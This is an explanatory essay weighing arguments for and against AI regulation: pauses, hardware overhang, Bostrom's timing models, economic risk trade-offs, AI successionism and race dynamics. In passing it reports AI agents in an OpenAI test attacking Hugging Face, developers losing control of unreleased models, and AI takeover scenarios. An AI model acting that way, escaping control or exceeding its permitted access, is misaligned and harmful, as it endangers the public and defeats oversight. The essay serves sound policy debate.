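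He doesn't support zero regulation. He wants rules for high-risk uses of AI, disclosure of how developers built their models, and safety checks before anyone connects AI to some sensitive infrastructure. He would leave development itself unregulated because he thinks a model can't harm anyone until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face shows a difficulty with this distinction. The agents were taking part in a test at OpenAI, so a law that covered only commercial products would not have applied to them.

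### Pauses

Nora Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that stopping development would also be dangerous, because alignment researchers make progress by testing their ideas on real models. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, these researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and she thinks much of their theoretical work from that period was useless or misleading. She expects research during a pause to suffer in the same way.

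Belrose also warns of a hardware overhang, which would build up if chips kept improving while AI development stopped. Most proposals for a pause don't cover chip research. If the computing power that a dollar buys continues to double every 2.5 years, then after a pause of *t* years it will have grown by a factor of

2^(t/2.5)

This is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. Once the pause ended, developers could quickly train far more powerful models and would have little time to notice and correct faults. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this.

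Finally, she expects a pause in only some countries to drive research underground or abroad, with the least careful researchers leaving first. She wouldn't want a worldwide pause either, because the global government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

A short pause would create a much smaller overhang. By the same formula, computing power per dollar would grow by only about 30% in one year. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the time companies reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Researchers would also have much more advanced models to study than they had in 2023.

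Belrose puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of her essay replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. Her case also relies partly on optimism about alignment. She thinks GPT-4 is already well aligned, and that AI is easier to control than people or animals because researchers can inspect and change every part of it. Someone with a high p(doom) probably doesn't share this optimism, and so has more reason to fear continued development.

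### Safety measures that postpone failure

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2024) presents an argument that safety measures increase the danger. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk to improve her grip when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

The version for AI has four premises:

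- AI will certainly fail at some point. A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't adopt safety measures. Suppose that AI without them fails early and kills 10,000 people, while AI with them fails only when it can kill a billion. Safety measures then look terrible, unless they also make the later failure very unlikely. If they reduce its probability to *p*, they save lives on average only if

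p × 1,000,000,000 < 10,000

so *p* must be below 0.001%. Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that safety could become this reliable. It depends on fallible people and equipment, and each further improvement is harder to achieve, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped defenders as much as it increased the danger, the danger would sometimes get ahead for a while.

The argument's weakness is that it covers only the first failure. If developers carry on after a small disaster, the large one may happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack would then be deadlier. They reply that the destruction of the village might prevent later attacks, perhaps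 because the town would take more precautions. But this reply assumes that precautions work, which they doubt in the case of AI. They accept that such cases are complicated.

The argument also does not favor zero regulation in particular. It counts equally against compulsory safety measures and the many that developers adopt voluntarily. Cappelen and his colleagues suggest that its policy consequences could include restrictions on hardware or a ban on some AI research.

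### Totalitarianism and executive power

A strict limit on AI development might require very intrusive enforcement. Howard argues that people could train large models by connecting ordinary computers over the internet, so a government would have to monitor personal computers to stop them.

In a comment on Tabarrok's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the regulation needed to satisfy people with a p(doom) above 80% has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe itself. It could lead to totalitarianism, or put governments in charge of alignment when companies would have done it better. He therefore doubts that people who estimate the risk at 10% are still natural allies of people who estimate it above 80%.

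Suppose that a global system of control would remove all risk from AI but had a 15% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Someone whose p(doom) is 80% would estimate that the system reduces total existential risk from 80% to 15%, while someone whose p(doom) is 10% would estimate that it raises the total from 10% to 15%. The second person should oppose the system even though she takes the danger from AI seriously.

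Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery. Operations often go badly, but doctors still operate on patients who would probably die without treatment. The comparison suits someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% better than someone who puts it at 10% and thinks the patient will probably recover unaided. Kokotajlo also asked Ngo which serious proposals carried such a risk, and Ngo's comments on the post don't name any. Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal was to move all AGI research into a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run. This would concentrate power, although he hoped that a diverse group of members would watch one another.

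Another reader, Wei Dai, said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism. He thinks AGI makes it more likely, and he supports a pause partly to give people time to prevent it. If he is right, leaving AI unregulated also carries a risk of totalitarianism, so the 15% in the example should not count only against regulation.

Opponents also worry about how an ordinary government would use new powers. In November 2026, Londono warned against giving the executive branch too much discretion over AI. He wanted the law to set an objective threshold for a catastrophe and give companies a hearing before a judge.

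Some bills would give officials a great deal of power. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) criticizes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. According to Reason, the department could nationalize the technology if it judged certain disasters likely enough, and that possibility would discourage companies from advancing it.

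The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model that causes catastrophic harm, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* in Tom's Hardware. A company that defied a shutdown order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill would generally apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, built by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Lieu's office.

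Ted Lieu argues that the government needs a clear legal authority and process for shutting down dangerous models. He points out in his office's *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled* that the White House had already clamped down on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The executive had intervened without a comprehensive AI law. People who fear executive power may therefore want some AI law, because Congress would have to pass one to impose the limits that Londono recommends.

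If the threshold for action is high, officials might have to wait until people had died. The FRONTIER Act, another 2026 bill, partly avoids this problem by separating what the government can learn from what it can do. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the act's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model, even if nobody is harmed. But the post also says the government could act only on large events.

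### Which laws the arguments count against

Most of these arguments are much stronger against a licensing system or a pause than against a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents.

| Reason regulation might increase the danger | Publishing and reporting duties | Licensing | Pause or ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms shape the rules | Slightly | Strongly | Slightly |
| Compliance takes safety staff away from better work | Slightly | Strongly | No |
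| Officials favor firms they already know | No | Strongly | If there are exemptions |
| The country loses influence over AI | No | Slightly | Strongly, if others continue |
| Power concentrates in the largest developers | No | Strongly | If there are exemptions |
| Computing power builds up | No | No | Strongly, if long |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny | No | Slightly | Strongly, if worldwide |

Capture affects every rule to some extent, because any rule gives companies something to lobby about. Reporting duties and licensing both take up safety staff's time, though licensing takes much more. The other mechanisms arise only when an official can refuse permission or someone must enforce a ban. The climber argument doesn't fit in the table, because it applies to anything that delays the first failure, including voluntary measures.

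In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Kokotajlo made a minimum proposal that avoids most of these problems. He would require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish a document explaining what goals and limits their AI was supposed to have and why they believed it had them. A small laboratory wouldn't need anyone's permission to do research, and the public would learn more about the largest companies.

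Kokotajlo also worries about regulatory capture, and said it was part of the reason he left OpenAI. He feared that rules based on testing would end up exempting the big companies that most needed to stop. He thinks a simple pause is harder to corrupt than a complicated law. The FRONTIER Act would address part of the problem by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

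These arguments support zero regulation only if light rules will turn into heavy ones. That could happen, because once a reporting law exists, an agency has staff and a budget, companies have lobbyists who specialize in it, and Congress can add a licensing requirement after the next incident. But Congress can require licenses without passing a reporting law first, and it may write a worse licensing law if it acts in a panic with little information about what developers are building.

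## The view that the danger is worth accepting

A person can also think AI is dangerous, accept that a law might make it safer, and still oppose the law because it would delay AI's benefits. If those benefits include cures for most diseases, people AI could have saved will die during the delay.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, but not those of people who might be created. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because people are already dying without superintelligence. About 170,000 die every day, and everyone now alive will probably be dead within a century or so. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others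 have made, since someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

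(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the annual death rate without superintelligence, m1 is the rate after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so m0 is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. If life is equally good before and after, q0 and q1 cancel out and the limit is 97% again. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

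When a reader criticized the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at risks up to that level, not that such a risk is acceptable. A gamble can raise life expectancy and still not be worth taking. His paper notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. The model also leaves out the option of launching later.

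### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes that option. Safety researchers reduce the risk while everyone waits, but people die in the meantime. Suppose that a launch today would have a probability p0 of killing everyone, and that research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. After t years the risk is

p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

It is better to wait as long as the risk is above

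(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and to launch once it falls to that level. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, it will be 47.5% after one year and 45.1% after two. The formula recommends launching when it reaches 32%, after 8.8 years. Life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

The delays below come from his formulas. The last column applies a 3% discount rate, so a year of life counts for less the further in the future it is.

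| Risk today | Annual fall in risk | Best delay | Best delay with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 5% | 18.0 years | 24.4 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research progresses quickly, a short wait removes most of the risk, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves so little that people may do better to accept the risk now.

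Discounting usually favors waiting because the main benefit of superintelligence is centuries of extra life, mostly far in the future, while an early death would take away years that people value almost fully. At a discount rate of 3%, the limit in the first model falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

If life would be much better after superintelligence, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But a better life can justify only so much risk. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should wait while the risk was above 52%, assuming it fell by 5% a year.

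The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%, but the real rate is about 0.7%, because most people alive today will die much later, in old age. Under the formula, a death rate of 0.7% would mean waiting until the risk fell to 11%, not 32%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 5% of its current level each year, that would take about 30 years, and by then today's population would be older and dying faster. The best delay on Bostrom's other assumptions is therefore probably between 9 and 30 years.

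In his later models, he drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a steady rate. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for another year, then slow down. On many assumptions, the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

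Another model adds safety tests. Nobody knows at first where the system's chance of killing everyone falls between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of its tests. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can expose a very dangerous system. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

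Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy. He shares several of Nora Belrose's worries about pauses, including a hardware overhang, and adds some of his own. People who saw no benefit from an early pause might refuse a later one that would help more. An exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

He most favors a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, but there is a greater risk that it would continue after it had stopped being useful. He says that allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that the standards would be hard to write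 precisely.

### Barnett's comparison with ordinary deaths

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, makes a simpler calculation in the comments on Tabarrok's post. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's population died each year. If advanced AI would have saved those people, a one-year pause would result in the deaths of 0.7% of everyone alive, or about 56 million people. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore support the pause only if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

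Barnett puts his p(doom) at not much more than 10%, so a one-year pause would have to remove about 7% of the danger to be justified. He finds that plausible but is skeptical of the reasons people have given for expecting it. Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the 0.7-point comparison for people who focus on the living, but he thinks a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten points, enough to justify it even for the sake of an elderly relative with cancer. The two disagree mainly about how much safer a one-year pause would make AI.

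The comparison gives less support to someone with a very high p(doom). If she puts the risk at 80%, the minimum reduction that would justify a pause is less than 1% of that risk. She can oppose a pause on these grounds only if she thinks a year of extra work would achieve almost nothing. Another reader pointed out that the calculation should use the risk if someone builds AGI, not Barnett's overall figure.

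A ten-year pause would do about 7 points of harm by the same measure, equal to most of the risk that Barnett sees, so he objects to "burdensome regulations that appreciably delay AI". He also defends giving special weight to his own family and friends, and has no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he loves for a slightly better chance that the human species survives.

### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

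AI might also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction this would justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States historically. Each year of using it also carries a small probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI as long as

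δ × v ≤ g

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further wealth. If δ is 1%, society should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

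How long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Society should then use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop when the risk reaches 2%.

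These results depend heavily on the assumed annual risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, then δ × v is 12%, which is more than the growth rate, so society shouldn't use AI at all. Jones says he made up both figures to illustrate the trade-off.

In his second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Benefit if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
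|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If γ is 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a 3% risk of extinction. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, a risk of about one in four becomes worth taking. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are measured in the same units. Extra years also don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

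Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious result with a similar model that considers only the gain in consumption. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that people discount the future at 3%. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5, a value they consider realistic. At 1.5, consumption without AI already provides more than 99% of the well-being it would provide with AI, so humanity would be risking extinction for a very small gain. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and that it may be better not to develop such AI if the risk can't be eliminated.

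Most economists use values of γ above 1. At those values, wealth alone can't justify the risks that many AI researchers report, so the case for accepting a 10% risk depends mainly on longer lives.

### AI successors

Some people who expect AI to replace humanity do not see this as a total loss. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) calls those who favor replacement "AI successionists". Barnett holds a milder view. He thinks unaligned AIs will probably have moral value, meaning their interests would matter for their own sake, and gives this as one reason for opposing very strong controls on AI.

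A supporter of this view can argue that a life matters because of how it feels to live it, or because the one living it has goals that can succeed or fail. Neither requires being human or made of cells. If AI systems have experiences and goals, a civilization of them could contain friendship, discovery and happiness, perhaps far more than a human civilization. Humans already leave the world to descendants whose values would shock them, and few people think this makes the future worthless.

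This view makes the same p(doom) less alarming. If a future run by AI would be 90% as valuable as one run by humans, a 20% chance of replacement is only as bad for the long-term future as a 2% chance of losing everything. If the two futures would be equally valuable, protecting the long-term future is no reason for delay. The remaining concern is harm to people alive today, which Barnett compares with the deaths that a delay would cause.

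The successor view doesn't fit well with Bostrom's calculation. On a strict person-affecting view, creating new minds, human or artificial, does not count as a benefit, so a happy civilization of AIs would not compensate anyone for being killed. Bostrom sets aside the moral status of digital minds.

An AI could also have moral value and still create a bad future. It might suffer, make copies of itself that suffer, or use all its resources for a goal that benefits nobody. Intelligence wouldn't prevent this, because an AI can be intelligent without caring about others. Nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, and if they aren't, a takeover might leave a world with no experiences in it. Someone who hopes for worthy successors therefore has a reason to find out what kind of AI she is building before it takes over, and may want a delay to do so.

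### Future generations

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, criticizes Bostrom for counting only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who could live in the future. If those people count, extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, while a delay of a few decades does them very little harm.

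Even a modest concern for future people changes the result. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone who would give up a tenth of her life expectancy for future generations should wait about 22 years instead of 9. The risk at launch would then be 16% instead of 32%.

In Jones's model, which gives weight to future generations, large risks can still be worth accepting if AI lowers the death rate, because future people would live longer too. But he compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If humanity could have the same medicine 20 years later at half the risk, future people would have good reason to prefer the delay. Jones also says it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk.

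In response to critics, Bostrom has said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that its implications are worth working out separately. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to this view "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after publishing the case for it. The paper states the restriction in its title and introduction, but it also presents the surgery comparison as simply the right one.

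Most people probably hold neither a strict person-affecting view nor the view that future people count as much as people alive today. Governments spend far more on the living than on distant generations, but few voters would be indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone alive could first live out a happy life.

### Consent

Surgeons normally need the patient's consent, but Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss it. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks might go too far. He asks for the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

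He doubts that they would give it. The paper measures how long and how well people would live, but people also care about other things, such as what happens to humanity after they die. He expects that most people would refuse 1,000 years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. This is a guess, but if he is right, launching superintelligence for their benefit would be extremely paternalistic.

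A supporter of early launch can reply that the majority would also be deciding for other people. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A dying woman might accept a 20% risk, and a pause would take away her only chance. However, the pause would leave her with an illness she already has, while the launch would impose a new danger on healthy people who had refused it.

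Consent is a particular problem for zero regulation, because a company can launch a system without asking anyone outside the company. A legislature at least gives voters some influence over the decision. That influence is an imperfect substitute for the consent Häggström wants, because an American law would represent only Americans and a launch would endanger everyone.

### Whether AI would end aging

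The argument doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would end aging. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and people otherwise lived 40 more, the average would be 176 years. The limit in Bostrom's first model would still be 77%.

The case for accepting the danger depends on people valuing the extra centuries. Some think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. On that view, superintelligence offers less and the young have more to lose, so the best delay is considerably longer. Bostrom replies that people undervalue long life because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to keep living,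 but weaker evidence about whether they would risk everyone's death for another thousand years.

The calculations also assume that everyone would receive the treatments. If AI saved only half of the people who would otherwise die each year, because the rest couldn't afford treatment or medicine couldn't help them, a one-year pause in Barnett's comparison would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.35 points.

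Ordinary medical research, or specialized AI that is no threat to humanity, might produce these treatments without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would change his results. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at present. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is still decades away. If specialized AI could produce the treatments, another option, which his models don't examine, would be to restrict general-purpose frontier models while encouraging AI built for medicine.

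### Safer ways to get the same benefits

The chances of a good or a bad outcome from AI depend on how companies build it, which people in this debate often overlook. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of utopia may decide that AI is worth the risk, but her estimates assume that companies build it in the way she expects. A patient who would benefit from an operation with a 10% death rate should still ask whether another surgeon has a death rate of 2%. Similarly, people who want the benefits AI could provide have a strong reason to avoid building it carelessly, since they would lose all of those benefits if it went wrong.

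Talking about p(doom) as a single number wrongly suggests that AI has a fixed risk that humanity must accept or decline. Bostrom's timing models partly avoid this problem by comparing launch dates and allowing for tests, but they don't compare different kinds of AI or different developers.

Supporters of this view can reply that there may be no safer route, because restrictions could leave the work to less careful developers, as Belrose fears. That could be true, but it depends on how other developers would respond to restrictions, and the benefits of AI are not evidence about that.

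### Rules that cause little delay

This argument counts against a law only to the extent that the law delays AI. A ban would delay it indefinitely, and a strict licensing system might delay it by years. But a company can publish a safety plan or report an incident while its engineers keep working. If a duty to do these things delayed superintelligence by a week, it would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.013 percentage points to pass Barnett's test. Barnett is open to a one-year pause if the benefits are large enough, so his argument gives him little reason to oppose a duty that causes a delay of only a few days.

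Bostrom's results could support some regulation. In his models, the best policy is often a short pause after AGI becomes available, and a longer one if the system fails its safety tests. A company with a lead of a few months may be overtaken if it waits a year. Someone who accepts his reasoning might therefore want a law that made all the leading companies wait, provided the pause ended on time.

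Someone who objects to every delay would also have to look beyond laws made specifically for AI. Bostrom mentions that chip export restrictions, taxes on data centers and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers could all slow AI down. By this reasoning, a court order that stopped a launch under ordinary tort law would lead to as many deaths as an AI statute that caused the same delay.

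## The view that a substantial danger requires new law

General law works best when a court can measure the harm and order someone to pay for it. Supporters of new law argue that an AI catastrophe would not meet these conditions. They also argue that even well-meaning developers will take too many risks if only general law restrains them.

### Harm to outsiders

A developer decides how much to spend on safety, but most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no say in the decision and no stake in the company. Economists call harm to such outsiders an externality. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. On average, the precaution would protect only $100 million of the shareholders' money, so a company that cared only about its value would refuse. But it would save 800,000 lives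 on average, at about $1,250 each.

AI executives would die in a catastrophe too, which gives them a reason for caution that the owner of a polluting factory may lack. But each risks only their own life, and a successful launch could make them rich and famous.

AI also benefits outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. Developers may therefore have too little reason to build AI, as well as too little reason to make it safe. This weakens the case for delaying AI but strengthens the case for making developers spend more on safety, because a catastrophe would also destroy benefits they could not have charged for.

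### Harm that nobody can undo

The usual remedy for an externality is to make the company responsible pay for the harm. When a court orders a polluter to pay damages, the victims are compensated and other companies learn what to avoid. Neither could happen after human extinction, so a law meant to prevent extinction has to work in advance, while people still disagree about whether the danger is real.

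In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner proposed a way to decide in such cases without guessing the probability of a disaster. A government can divide what it spends on prevention by the loss it would suffer in the disaster. The result is the minimum probability of disaster that would justify the spending.

The same method applies to a draft AI bill from June 2026, which would have given a federal office for AI standards $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The office would be worth its $100 million a year if it lowered the annual risk of extinction by 1 in 34 million. But a law that raised the risk by the same amount would cancel the benefit,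 so the calculation supports a law only if that law makes AI safer on balance.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has long criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle, because inaction carries risks too and a rule against all risk would forbid every option. In *Maximin* (2020), he considers the rule that governments should choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. He thinks this is usually a terrible way to regulate, but accepts that it may make sense when the worst result is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, unless following it would mean giving up enormous benefits.

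AI may offer enormous benefits, so Sunstein's exception might not apply. The rule also gives little help in choosing between AI laws. Extinction is the worst possible result with or without a reporting law, so the rule treats the two options as equal even if reporting makes extinction much less likely.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already requires governments to regulate AI to reduce the danger of extinction, even though scientists disagree about its probability. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which would bind states without a treaty on AI. They also cite human rights law, which requires states to protect life, because extinction threatens every life. They say that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, do not directly address extinction.

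Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. The United States has denied that it is binding, for example in a 1990s trade dispute with Europe over hormone-treated beef. Even if governments clearly had a duty to regulate, it would be unclear whether a reporting law would satisfy that duty or a ban would be needed.

### Competition between developers

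Developers may cut safety even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Suppose two companies are racing to build a product worth $1 trillion to the winner. If both keep their full safety programs, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 2% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If only one cuts its program to move faster, its chance of winning rises to 80% and the risk of catastrophe to 10%. If both cut, their chances are equal again and the risk is 18%.

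The table shows the expected gain of each company in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps its safety program | B cuts its safety program |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safety program | A: 490, B: 490 | A: 180, B: 720 |
| A cuts its safety program | A: 720, B: 180 | A: 410, B: 410 |

A and B each gain $230 billion by cutting their programs, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut them, which leaves each $80 billion worse off than if both had kept them. Everyone else faces a risk of 18% instead of 2%.

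A law could solve the problem by fining any company that cuts its program, but the fine would have to exceed $230 billion. The June draft set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year for a single violation. The figures in the example are invented, but a fine that is small compared with the potential gain won't change what companies do. Anthropic has proposed penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A power to stop the launch would avoid having to set the right fine.

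The argument assumes that safety work slows a company down. If customers avoid unreliable AI, a careful company may win more business than a careless one. Companies can also choose to withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a company about to lose the race is much less able to do this than one that is ahead.

### The public's claim to decide

People normally need a good justification for exposing others to a serious risk of death without their agreement. Developers can't ask 8 billion people individually, and no institution exists to carry out Häggström's demand for a worldwide majority. In a democracy, elected representatives usually decide on people's behalf which risks companies may impose. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians without their agreement, but they have to follow traffic laws that the pedestrians' representatives made.

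Surveys suggest that Americans want their representatives to do more about AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues report a November NBC exit poll in which most voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote.

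Voters giving these answers may be thinking of jobs, chatbots or electricity prices rather than extinction. The consent argument also gives the public only the right to decide, so it doesn't require any particular law. If voters understood the danger and elected a Congress that chose to leave AI alone, zero regulation would have as much democratic support as a ban.

### How the remedy depends on the estimate

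People who accept all of these arguments can still want very different laws. A strong law may remove more of the risk from AI, but it may also do more harm by delaying benefits or concentrating power. People with a higher p(doom) expect a strong law to do more good.

The table gives an invented example. It measures a law's harm in the same units as the risk, so a harm of 10 points is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. The last three columns show the net benefit in percentage points for people with different estimates.

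| Law | Share of risk removed | Harm | p(doom) of 1% | p(doom) of 10% | p(doom) of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Audits and emergency powers | 20% | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| Worldwide ban | 90% | 10 | −9.1 | −1 | 62 |

With these figures, reporting is best for anyone who puts the risk below about 3%, audits are best between about 3% and 14%, and a ban is best above that. Different assumptions would move these thresholds, and two people with the same p(doom) may disagree about how well a law would work.

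### Public reporting

Kokotajlo's minimum proposal requires the least from government. It would make developers report what their internal systems can do and what goals those systems are supposed to have. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Kokotajlo explains that he wants developers to justify their claims in public so that outsiders can see if a company has no better argument than that it trained its AI to have good goals and has seen no evidence of deception.

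Many advocacy groups think the public knows too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups added that voluntary disclosure reveals only what the companies allow.

Reporting reduces the risk only if customers, employees, investors or governments act on what they read. By itself, it doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, and it might speed up the race if a company learns from a report that its rival is ahead.

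### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate without regulating heavily yet. They call this "radical optionality". It relies on four assumptions:

- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- Any technology this powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
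- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

To support the third assumption, they point out that few people would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, however much they dislike regulation of nuclear power plants. The last assumption is their reply to people who would rather wait. A government has to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and pass laws that allow it to act. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late to respond in a measured way and may regulate in a panic.

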